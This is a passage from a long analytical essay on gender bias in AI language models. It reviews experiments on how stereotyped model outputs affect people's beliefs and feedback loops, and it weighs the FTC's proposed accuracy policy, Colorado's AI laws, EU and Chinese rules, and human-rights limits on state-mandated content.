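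Bai and colleagues suggest that hidden associations matter most when a model compares people with each other. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favoured women when choosing between two résumés but came close to parity when rating each résumé alone. The larger gap in direct comparisons fits that suggestion, but the preference for women doesn't, because a model that links women with weddings and men with offices might be expected to choose the man for an office job. A model's word associations and its choices in hiring tests are therefore weak evidence about each other.

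### The 133 systems

UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* (June 2026) begins with a statistic that appears often in the public debate: a study of 133 AI systems found gender bias in 44% of them, and both gender and racial bias in 26%. It does not cite the study or give its date. The UN's news service repeated the figure as evidence that "the problem is widespread" (Carmo, *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*).

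UN Women's 2024 explainer attributes the study to the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership. Two of the center's staff, Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi, had published the figure in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* in 2021. They described their sample as "around 133 biased systems across industries from 1988 to present day", but UN Women left out the word "biased" when it cited the study.

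The sample came from a public list, the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership's *Bias in Artificial Intelligence* tracker, which collects documented examples of bias and invites readers to send in more. The list excludes systems with no known bias. The 44% (59 systems) is the share of known biased systems whose bias involved gender, so it doesn't measure how common gender bias is among AI systems overall.

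The list is also weak evidence about today's chatbots. Smith and Rustagi published their analysis more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and their examples include credit scoring, speech recognition and face recognition. By their count, only 28.2% of the gender-biased systems reinforced stereotypes, although no whole number out of 59 gives that percentage. The list does support the narrower claim that by 2021 people had documented gender bias in dozens of systems across many industries. The résumé and story experiments, which have a known comparison population, better support UN Women's broader concern.

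### What the evidence means for the dispute

Current models do not mirror society accurately. A developer who wanted them to would have to reduce the share of women among fictional nurses, close the invented age gap in résumés, and restore some of the unflattering behaviour that post-training suppresses. These changes all require deliberate intervention, so people who favour mirroring cannot object to intervention as such.

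People who want models to correct social patterns can't assume that every error disadvantages women. A general instruction to favour women more would increase the preference for them in hiring, and it might do nothing about the lower salaries or the missing years of experience. Anyone who wants models to treat applicants equally should also object to the preference for women. People who think past disadvantage justifies that preference would have to defend it openly, within the legal limits on preferring one sex.

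The evidence supports trying to separate description from recommendation, but it also shows that current training is far from achieving this. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that training a model to behave well also changes its predictions of how others behave. A developer might need to consult a base model or survey data before the post-trained model answers questions about what people actually do.

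The main missing evidence is a direct comparison between models and human recruiters. Researchers could give the same résumés, with the names swapped, to working recruiters and to the models employers now use, along with those models' base versions where available. They would need roughly 1,000 independent decisions from each group to distinguish one that chooses women 56% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time. To study the stories and résumés that models write, researchers could use an open model whose training text is public and compare its output with both that text and labour statistics. This would separate the patterns the model inherited from those that training added.

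If recruiters turned out to favour women as often as the models do, a consistent supporter of mirroring would have to accept the models' preference, and the only argument left against that preference would be that men and women should be treated equally.

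## Do a model's outputs change what people believe?

Some critics fear that models entrench stereotypes, and others fear that developers use them to manipulate the public. Both groups assume that what a model writes affects what people believe. If it doesn't, the treaty argument for regulating stories loses its second premise. The objection to manipulation also weakens, though trying to improve readers could still be condescending.

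A person who reads many stories about female nurses might underestimate how many nurses are men, start to think that men are less suited to nursing, or discourage a son from applying. Any of these effects can occur without the others. Most experiments measure estimates and attitudes within minutes of exposure, and there is much less evidence about effects on careers.

### Pictures of people at work

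Some of the largest effects concern jobs that participants know nothing about. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans pages of image-search results for four obscure trades, including peruker (a wigmaker). The people pictured were 90% men for some trades and 50% men for the others. Before seeing a page with equal numbers of men and women, participants thought a woman was more likely than a man to work in the trade about 39% of the time, and afterwards 58% of the time. After seeing a mostly male page, they thought so 31% of the time.

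Participants then chose between a man and a woman for a job in each trade. Judging by the test statistics that Vlasceanu and Amodio report, they picked the woman about 64% of the time after seeing a page with equal numbers of men and women, and 39% after seeing a mostly male one. In two further studies, with 137 and 128 participants, people chose women more often after seeing pages that showed mostly women.

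A gap of 25 percentage points after one page of pictures is large, but the pictures were almost the only evidence participants had. Someone who has never heard of perukers and sees nine men and one woman can reasonably infer that most perukers are men, though that is no reason to reject a female applicant. Most people have met nurses, so a page of pictures would probably change their beliefs about nurses less. Participants also saw both kinds of page and answered the same question before and after, so some may have guessed the study's purpose.

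Effects on familiar jobs seem smaller. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 experiment in which image-search results shifted people's perceptions of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) showed people six AI-generated portraits of accountants, mathematicians or tailors, then asked what percentage of that profession in the United States are men. Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw six men gave higher estimates, and those who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist made no significant difference.

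AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate isn't always more accurate. More than half of American accountants are women, so six male accountants give a false impression. A set of nurses split evenly between men and women would probably mislead people in the other direction, by making male nurses seem much more common than they are (12.7%).

Written descriptions may have less influence than pictures. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues had 423 Americans use Google to find either pictures or written descriptions of 22 occupations. They then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples, before giving the same ratings. On average, the picture group's ratings were 0.06 further from neutral than either other group's, while the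 text and control groups hardly differed.

The participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair women with the arts and men with science. The picture group showed more bias than the control group, immediately and three days later. The difference between the picture and text groups could have been due to chance, and Guilbeault and colleagues regard the implicit results as only suggestive.

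The weak effect of text is only partly reassuring about language models, because a news article can describe nursing without mentioning anyone's sex, but a story about a nurse usually has to use "he" or "she". Among participants who found descriptions that did specify a sex, the gap between pictures and text was again modest, with average ratings 0.41 from neutral for pictures and 0.35 for text.

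### Writing with a model and taking its advice

People who write with a model often reject suggestions that contradict a stereotype. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) asked 414 people to write short stories on their phones. Most saw suggested next words that either followed a stereotype or went against it. The table shows the ratio of male to female characters in the participants' stories.

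| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

Stereotypical suggestions made no significant difference, perhaps because people already wrote stereotypical characters without them. Suggestions of a woman had a clear effect, but men still outnumbered women in every row. This complicates both mirroring and correcting. Women were 26.3% of American detectives in 2023, and Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a model suggested women at that rate, only 17.7% of the detectives in the finished stories would be women. To reach 26.3% in the stories, the model would have to suggest a woman 52.2% of the time.

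The experiment recorded what people wrote, not what they believed afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* also measured attitudes, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about public issues while an assistant offered biased completions, and in a survey after the task their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, but not gender.

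Naaman, one of the researchers, is worried about elections. He says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that to flip one, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The change in attitude would have to last until polling day, and a survey taken right after the task can't show whether it does.

Advice about individual people can also strengthen or weaken stereotypes. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 participants looked at strangers' faces and chose the character traits that seemed to fit. They chose first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that followed gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped. Recommendations that contradicted stereotypes eliminated the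 original bias and even reversed it, though participants followed them less readily. Contrary advice was more persuasive when it was part of a fuller description written by GPT-3.5.

Allan and colleagues measured people's choices while the advice was in front of them, so some participants may have followed it without changing their minds. Baumler and Daumé cite an experiment on bids for rental houses that shows the difference. Explanations from a biased AI led participants to treat Black hosts worse, but the effect did not persist once the AI's suggestions stopped.

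### How long counter-stereotypes last

The best-known evidence on how long such effects last concerns race. In 2014 Calvin Lai and colleagues compared 17 brief interventions for reducing implicit racial preferences, and those that showed people counter-stereotypical examples were among the most effective. They retested nine interventions in a follow-up with 6,321 participants, published in 2016. All nine reduced implicit preferences immediately, but none had a detectable effect after a delay of several hours to several days.

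If the effects of counter-stereotypes fade this quickly, those of stereotypical pictures and stories may too. But people encounter a model's default repeatedly. Suppose a child reads one story every evening and each story has the same initial effect. If nine-tenths of the effect disappears by the next evening, the total never exceeds about 1.1 times the effect of one story. If only a tenth disappears, the total approaches ten times the effect of one story. The rate of fading between exposures therefore matters more than the size of the initial effect, and few experiments measure that rate.

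*From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested counter-stereotypes written by ChatGPT. In the study, 1,247 Americans read ten short exchanges in the style of social media. For some participants, five of the exchanges contained a stereotype, such as the claim that women are bad at science, followed by a reply. The reply either gave contrary facts or said the trait isn't specific to one sex. Neither kind of reply significantly changed implicit or explicit bias overall. Participants still rated the replies at 63% and 64% for effectiveness, so asking people which messages work is a poor way to choose one.

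The effects may have differed by group. After factual replies, participants over 35 had less implicit bias than the control group, while younger women had more. The increase among younger women is weak evidence of backlash, because the researchers compared many groups and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven if the replies had no effect. The replies also appeared beside the stereotypes they answered, whereas a story can include a male nurse without mentioning that anyone finds him unusual.

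Positive examples can also cause backlash. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Rudman and Phelan in which women read biographies of people in non-traditional roles, such as a female surgeon and a male nurse. Afterwards the women were less inclined to see themselves as leaders and less interested in traditionally masculine jobs, possibly because comparing oneself with a surgeon can be discouraging.

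A study by Palffy and colleagues found that counter-stereotypical framing and role models increased young women's applications for jobs in science and technology, but did not increase young men's applications for healthcare jobs that people associate with women, such as nursing. The young men may have had reasons that framing and role models couldn't change, such as pay, which would fit MacKinnon's view that conditions matter more than images.

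### Women leaders in Indian villages

Real examples can have lasting effects. A 1993 constitutional amendment required India to reserve a third of village council leaderships for women. In West Bengal, officials assigned the reserved posts at random, so researchers could compare villages that had to have a woman leader with villages that didn't. Lori Beaman and colleagues made this comparison in *Powerful Women* (2009), partly by having villagers judge the same political speech in a man's or a woman's voice.

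In villages that had never been required to have a woman leader, men considered women less effective even when the stated performance was identical. That bias disappeared among men in villages that had had a woman leader, but their preference for male leaders did not change. Villagers rated their first female leader as less effective than a man, but not their second. After ten years of quotas, women were more likely to stand for and win unreserved seats in villages that had had women leaders continuously.

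In 2012 Beaman and three co-authors reported on 8,453 surveys of adolescents and their parents in 495 villages. In villages where a woman had led for two election cycles, the gap between girls' and boys' aspirations was 32% smaller than in villages where the leader's post had never been reserved for a woman, and the gap in their education had closed.

These effects are larger and more durable than anything in the laboratory studies, but they came from real women in reserved seats, and a model can only depict such leaders. A village leader has a budget, and earlier research in West Bengal found that women leaders invested more in drinking water. Beaman and her co-authors think the girls' gains came mainly from the leaders' example, because young women's job opportunities had not changed. Even so, the girls could see that the post was open to women, and they had seen a woman they knew of use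 its powers.

Television is a closer comparison. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the spread of Brazil's Globo network, whose soap operas mostly featured women with few or no children. Women in areas that received Globo later had fewer children than women in areas that didn't. No law or public budget changed when the signal arrived, so this is better evidence about the effect of depictions than the Indian quotas are. The signal did not arrive at random, and it also carried news and advertising. But parents in those areas were more likely to name children after soap opera characters, which suggests they were paying attention to the fiction.

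Fiction can therefore probably influence major decisions over several years. It is uncertain whether a model's stories can do the same. Millions of Brazilians followed the same characters every night and talked about them, whereas a model writes a short story for one person, who may never think about the nurse again.

### Advertising rules

Since June 2019, Britain's advertising codes have banned gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence. In August 2019, in its first rulings under the new rule, the Advertising Standards Authority banned a cream cheese advertisement in which two distracted fathers lose track of their babies, and a car advertisement that showed men as astronauts and a woman sitting beside a pram. Advertisers may still show a woman shopping or a man doing home repairs.

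The rule shows that a regulator can judge individual depictions without setting a quota. It provides little evidence about beliefs, because it took effect nationwide at once and left no British comparison group. If fewer people now think fathers are incompetent, the reason could be the rule, longer parental leave or a general trend already under way.

Martin Eisend's *A meta-analysis of gender roles in advertising* (2010) combined 64 earlier studies to test whether advertising shapes society or reflects it. Changes in women's position tended to come before changes in advertising. That supports the view that advertisements mostly follow society, and is a reason to expect less from rules about advertising. The evidence is correlational, though, and doesn't rule out a modest influence of advertising on society.

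### When outputs become training data

A model's effect on each reader might be small and still matter if it influences the data used to train later models. People publish text that models have written, and developers collect it for training. Readers' own opinions may also change slightly, and later models learn from what those readers write and the ratings they give.

Suppose that in each new model's output, the odds that a nurse is a woman are 1.1 times the odds in its training text. The first model learns from text in which 12.7% of nurses are men, as in the US workforce. The table shows the percentage of nurses who are men in each model's output, depending on what the later models learn from.

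| Model | Only the previous model's stories | Half from the previous model, half matching the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 10th | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| 20th | 2.1% | 10.8% |

The first step changes one nurse in 100, which nobody would notice. If models learn only from each other, most of the men eventually disappear from their text. Steady independent text stops the drift at 10.8%, but only while it matches the workforce. It no longer stops the drift if human writers start to imitate the models.

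Correction can drift in the same way. If a developer multiplied the odds of a male nurse by 1.1 with each new model and trained only on the previous model's output, men would be in the majority by the 21st model. A developer with a target, whether 13% or 50%, has to measure each new model against it.

Researchers have produced one cycle of such a loop in a laboratory. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants, who began with no overall bias, then completed 300 trials, giving their own answer in each before seeing the classifier's. Their initial answers were "sad"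 56% of the time overall and 61% in the last block of trials.

The bias did not grow when people replaced the classifier. The classifier amplified it because the human answers were inconsistent, so favouring the more common answer improved its predictions. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers of which 53% were "sad", it labelled every group of faces sad. When they trained it on accurate answers, it was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias. A model may similarly favour the more common answer when a prompt doesn't specify a nurse's sex. But judging faces for half a second is very different from holding a view about men and nursing, and the participants' answers came from a single task.

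Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that loops of this kind will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity, which could be the share of nurses who are men. Each person keeps making observations that are individually unreliable but correct on average. The AI combines everyone's opinions, giving each a weight λ₁, and reports the result. Each person gives that report a weight λ₂ and treats it as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinion. The group becomes locked in to a wrong answer if

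(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which the weight of old opinions grows each time they pass through the AI and back. If this factor is above 1, that weight grows exponentially while new observations accumulate at a steady rate, so early mistakes outweigh later evidence. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1 and the group still finds the truth, but raising both weights to 0.12 makes the product 1.44, and the group no longer finds it.

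The result depends on people never realising that they are hearing their own opinions again. A product with a billion users also wouldn't necessarily cause lock-in because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger. Fact-checking and other independent sources work against lock-in too. These are easier to find for employment figures than for people's traits, so beliefs about traits are probably more exposed to the loop.

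The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy held an opinion taken from online debates and consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the copies converged near one end of the range. This shows that the loop can work among language models that receive no new evidence, whereas people usually receive some.

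Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety in these areas fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

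They call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know what caused the drops. Variety in messages is also an indirect measure of belief, because someone can ask about fewer subjects without changing their mind about any of them. The hypothesis is a good reason to monitor models and their users over time, but the data do not show that lock-in is happening, and none of the data concern gender stereotypes.

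### A trial lasting several years

Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials. They point out that AI companies are well placed to run them, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. A trial of whether defaults shift stereotypes would have to last for years and follow people who are still forming their ideas about work.

Suppose an education ministry gives the same writing assistant to 11-year-olds in several hundred schools and follows them until they are 18. A lottery assigns each school a default for characters whose sex the pupil hasn't specified. In one group of schools the assistant keeps its existing habits, in a second it matches the proportions of men and women in the workforce, in a third it writes equal numbers of men and women, and in a fourth it leaves characters' sex out wherever it can. Pupils in every group can still ask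 for any character they like. The lottery has to assign whole schools rather than individual pupils because classmates read each other's stories.

Each year, researchers would ask the pupils what share of nurses are men, whether men are as suited to nursing as women, and whether they would consider the job themselves. They would ask again a year after the assistant was withdrawn, to see whether any effects had faded. With the families' consent, they would also check college records to see who applied for nursing.

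Applications are the most important outcome and the hardest to study. If 1 boy in 100 would normally apply and a default raised that to 1.5, researchers would need about 7,700 boys in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because boys at the same school tend to be similar, the study could need twice as many, or about 150 schools per group with 100 boys in each. Detecting a small change in attitudes, equal to a tenth of the usual spread between pupils, would take about a fifth as many boys.

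The trial would measure the effect on readers, which the feedback loop depends on wherever it runs through people's opinions. It would not capture the whole loop, because a few hundred schools contribute little to the text that later models learn from. If the groups hardly differed after seven years, the sex of fictional nurses would matter much less than either side thinks. If pupils in the even-split schools overestimated the number of male nurses but boys there were no more likely to apply, the correction would have made pupils less accurate for no benefit. If more boys did apply, supporters of correction would have the evidence they now lack, and people who worry about manipulation would have proof that a developer can influence children's careers by changing a default.

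## May governments decide?

If a model's default could change who applies to nursing school, governments would have a reason to want a say in it. In 2026 public authorities gave developers conflicting instructions. In a March draft, the CEDAW Committee asked states to require AI companies to prevent and reduce gender bias. On 1 July the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed treating some steps a company might take to do this as deception.

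The Committee advises countries that have joined the treaty, and the United States hasn't. The FTC polices companies that sell to Americans. But a handful of companies supply both the United States and the treaty countries, often with the same models.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC acted on Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, in which President Trump told it to issue a statement on state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decisions.

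The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to give the best output they can. It concludes that consumers expect a model to pursue the aims they state or would take for granted, and have no reason to suspect a hidden ideological aim. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that under this reasoning a company may break the law if it steers a model towards an objective that users didn't request and wouldn't reasonably expect. The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices".

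The theory covers only deliberate choices. When a model invents a fact because of its technical limits, the FTC doesn't regard the error itself as deception. A company can also avoid liability by telling users truthfully what else the model is designed to achieve. A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough, and the further the aim departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

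The FTC is therefore not proposing to ban correction. A developer could make half the nurses in its stories men if it told users clearly that the model picks a character's sex at random unless they specify it.

The theory is persuasive for factual requests. Someone who asked Gemini for an image of a German soldier in 1943 expected a plausible one and had no way of knowing about Google's tuning. The theory is much less persuasive for the nurse stories, because someone who asks for one story has no ratio of men to women in mind and might not care how the model picked the nurse's sex.

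Because it focuses on intention, a policy against suppressing accuracy would also, oddly, tolerate an inaccurate model as long as nobody had meant it to be inaccurate. If a model portrays almost every nurse as a woman without anyone having chosen that, a developer who leaves it alone would apparently be safe. A developer who raised the share of men to 13% would be making the model more accurate, and one who raised it to 50% would need to tell users.

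The FTC (2026) voted 2-0 to publish the proposal and took comments until 31 July. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as proposed at the end of August. The FTC appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. Nobody seems to have challenged the proposal in court, and there would be little to challenge until the FTC adopts or applies it.

### Colorado's two laws

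Colorado is the FTC's main example of a state that pushes companies to distort AI outputs. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that the law required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law in April 2026. In its legal complaint, xAI described the law as an attempt "to embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026).

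The Justice Department (2026) joined the case two weeks later. It argued that the law denied people equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination. It was reasonable to challenge the exemption, since American courts now let employers prefer one group only in narrow circumstances. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the two sides then jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace the law. The legislators replaced it in May.

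The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and is narrower. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), it covers software whose output materially influences a consequential decision about a person, in fields such as hiring, housing, lending and health care. For example, a Denver hospital that uses software to shortlist nurses must tell applicants that it does so. If it rejects an applicant, it must explain in plain language what part the software played, and the applicant can have factual errors in their data corrected. If the applicant shows that the hospital discriminated, the new law divides the fault between the hospital and the developer, but existing Colorado law determines what counts as discrimination.

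These duties don't require the developer to select a set number of men, and the law doesn't cover stories. The FTC's objection is indirect. It fears that companies facing liability for unequal results will quietly adjust their outputs. Some may, but a developer could remove the influence of sex from a hiring model and describe the change in the documentation the law already requires. The developer would then comply with Colorado's law without deceiving anyone.

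That possibility weakens the FTC's claim to override the state. The FTC Act has no clause displacing state laws, so the FTC relies on implied preemption, which requires a conflict: either a company can't obey both laws, or the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC may argue that laws like Colorado's obstruct that purpose by making hidden distortion more likely. That argument seems a stretch, because a court would have to accept that a law obstructs honesty by creating a temptation to deceive.

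Colorado is still writing the detailed rules. It published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, says the attorney general has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

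### Replies to the FTC

The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia asked the FTC to drop the statement. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), they argue that models are not neutral even before anyone corrects them. They point out that developers already train models to refuse help with weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody calls this a suppression of accuracy. They also think most consumers expect the products they buy to comply with the law, including the law against discrimination.

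The first point is right, as the nurse stories show, but it doesn't fully answer the FTC. Even if a model started out biased, its developer can still mislead people about how it has changed the model. The comparison with weapons is also imperfect, because companies announce those restrictions. The attorneys general also claim that changes made to comply with discrimination law never reduce accuracy. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer-law group NCLC, objects more carefully that the FTC is wrong to assume *any* attempt to address bias reduces accuracy. As in the hospital example, the effect on accuracy depends on whether the original assessments were sound.

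*The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), by the civil-liberties groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, criticises the proposal on different grounds. It argues that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. In the strictest technical sense, accuracy means matching the statistics of the training text, which is one form of mirroring. The groups also point out that the FTC cites no survey or complaints to support its claims about what consumers expect.

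Their main objection is free speech. They ask readers to imagine an agency announcing that newspapers have implicitly promised the truth, so one with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. Few Americans would accept that as consumer protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and wrote that it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased". The groups think the same protection covers a developer's choices about a model. They also argue that the FTC favors one side, because it names "so-called 'equity'" as an objective that might displace accuracy.

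The FTC would probably reply that it is regulating companies' promises, and that misleading commercial statements have no such protection. That is a good answer when a company advertises strict factual accuracy and secretly trains its model for something else, but a much weaker one when the FTC infers the promise from the nature of the product and then judges the stories against it. The newspaper comparison also has limits. It suits a model that writes fiction or discusses politics, but software that ranks job applicants acts on them, even if its output is text.

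The argument about legal power is that an agency can use a policy statement to explain how it reads the law, but not to create duties or cancel state laws. The groups cite an attempt by the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, to enforce an internet policy statement against the cable company Comcast. A federal court threw out the order in 2010 because policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". Executive Order 14365 also calls for legislation to override state AI laws, which would hardly be necessary if the FTC could do it alone.

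Despite the statement's weak legal basis, developers may change their models to avoid an investigation, which is expensive even for a company that wins. The groups expect the FTC to choose its targets politically. They note that the agency took no action when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, although that is close to the hidden steering the FTC describes.

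### The government as a buyer

The administration had used the same language before Executive Order 14365. In July 2025, Executive Order 14319 barred federal agencies from buying language models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Trump gave Gemini's altered historical figures as an example. The order requires models to be neutral and to answer factual questions truthfully, and its examples of ideological ideas include unconscious bias and systemic racism. A supplier can partly comply by disclosing the model's system prompt, which contains its standing instructions.

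A government has more freedom when it buys models than when it regulates them. It may choose which textbooks its schools use without deciding what publishers may print, and the civil-liberties groups concede that the purchasing order may well be lawful for that reason. The same freedom would let a ministry in a treaty country buy only story generators that write as many male nurses as female ones. A large customer can still influence what everyone else receives, since developers may prefer to build one model rather than two. The order advises the government to be hesitant about regulating models in the private market, and the groups fairly complain that the FTC proposal regulates them anyway.

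### Europe and China

The European Union mostly regulates decisions made with AI. Article 10 of its AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits, and to take appropriate measures against them. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and grading students. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs.

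These duties were scheduled to start in August 2026. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Makers of general-purpose models already have to document how they looked for biases in their training data, but they don't have to ensure a particular mix of men and women in the fiction their models write. The EU's 2025 code of practice for the most powerful models gives four risks special attention, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but not stereotypes. The high-risk rules usually wouldn't apply to a school's story generator unless the school used it to assess pupils.

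China regulates the content itself. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid generating content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. The first draft of the rules would have required generated content to reflect those values. Under a 2024 technical standard for applying the rules, a provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from its test bank, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of them.

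The same article of the Chinese rules requires providers to prevent discrimination, including by sex, when they select training data and design algorithms. Equality is also one of the twelve official core values. A Chinese regulator could therefore use these rules to demand more male nurses in AI outputs. But the rules don't fix the direction of correction, so the Communist Party could later decide that patriotism or harmony requires stories about devoted mothers.

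### If one state may, may another?

Suppose one country requires every public chatbot to make half its fictional nurses men, because equality is official policy. Its neighbour, whose official policy favours the traditional family, requires chatbots' stories to show mothers at home and fathers at work. If a government's authority is enough to justify the first law, it is also enough to justify the second.

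The example of the neighbour is realistic. In 2022, a Russian presidential decree made preserving traditional values state policy, and in November 2024 Russia banned "propaganda" for a childless life in films, advertising and online. The civil-liberties groups put a similar case to the FTC, arguing that a later Commission could use the same power to declare that a model's answers on climate science or vaccines deceive consumers. They say they would oppose that just as firmly.

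Anyone who supports the first law and rejects the second needs a relevant difference between them.

**Treaties.** The first country may have promised to change stereotyped roles when it joined CEDAW. If the neighbour joined too, its law breaks that promise. This legal difference applies to Russia and China, both parties with no reservation to Article 5, which contains the duty. It doesn't apply to countries that haven't joined, like the United States, or that excluded the duty by a reservation.

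Consent also can't explain why equality should take priority, because states have agreed to protect traditional values too. Article 17(3) of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) gives states a duty to promote and protect "morals and traditional values recognized by the community". The next article requires them to eliminate every discrimination against women. A government bound by both has to reconcile them, and it can't do so by appealing to consent, since it agreed to both. Governments also make the treaties, so a woman who disagrees with hers has consented only in theory.

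**Human rights as a limit.** A better distinction is whether a law denies anyone's rights. A state may promote its values, but not by doing that, and a policy that treats women as unsuited to public life is more likely to do it than one that treats both sexes as suited to nursing. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, took a related view in 2011. It held that when states restrict speech to protect morals, as they sometimes may, the restrictions must not rest on a single tradition and must respect non-discrimination.

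The European Court of Human Rights applied this kind of limit in *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023), a case about a children's book. The Lithuanian writer Neringa Macatė published six fairy tales, two of which included same-sex marriages. Her publisher suspended distribution after complaints, then resumed it with a label warning that the book might harm children under 14. The court found that the suspension and the label violated her freedom of expression, because the authorities had no legitimate aim in presenting same-sex relationships as harmful.

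The limit also applies to correction. In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), the same court allowed compulsory sex education over parents' objections, but held that schools must teach in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and may not indoctrinate. A government that requires private developers to have their models write half of all nurses as men also restricts expression, so it must show that the rule is necessary. The evidence that stories change children's careers is too thin for a government to do so now.

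A traditionalist can correctly object that this limit assumes the answer, because equality between the sexes is built into the rights. The limit isn't neutral between equality and hierarchy, so its defenders have to argue that equality is right, as they would for any other law. They also shouldn't overstate what it forbids. A story about a contented mother at home violates nobody's rights, so the limit rules out the neighbour's compulsion but still allows such stories.

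The attorneys general stress that duties against discrimination are value judgements made by elected legislatures. By this standard, Colorado has a better claim to decide than the FTC. Colorado's legislature debated the law, replaced it and can amend it again. The FTC's position came from a presidential order and the votes of two appointed commissioners, who relied on general words that Congress wrote long before language models existed. The CEDAW Committee's detailed recommendations have no better claim than the FTC's position, though in many countries parliament had to approve the treaty itself.

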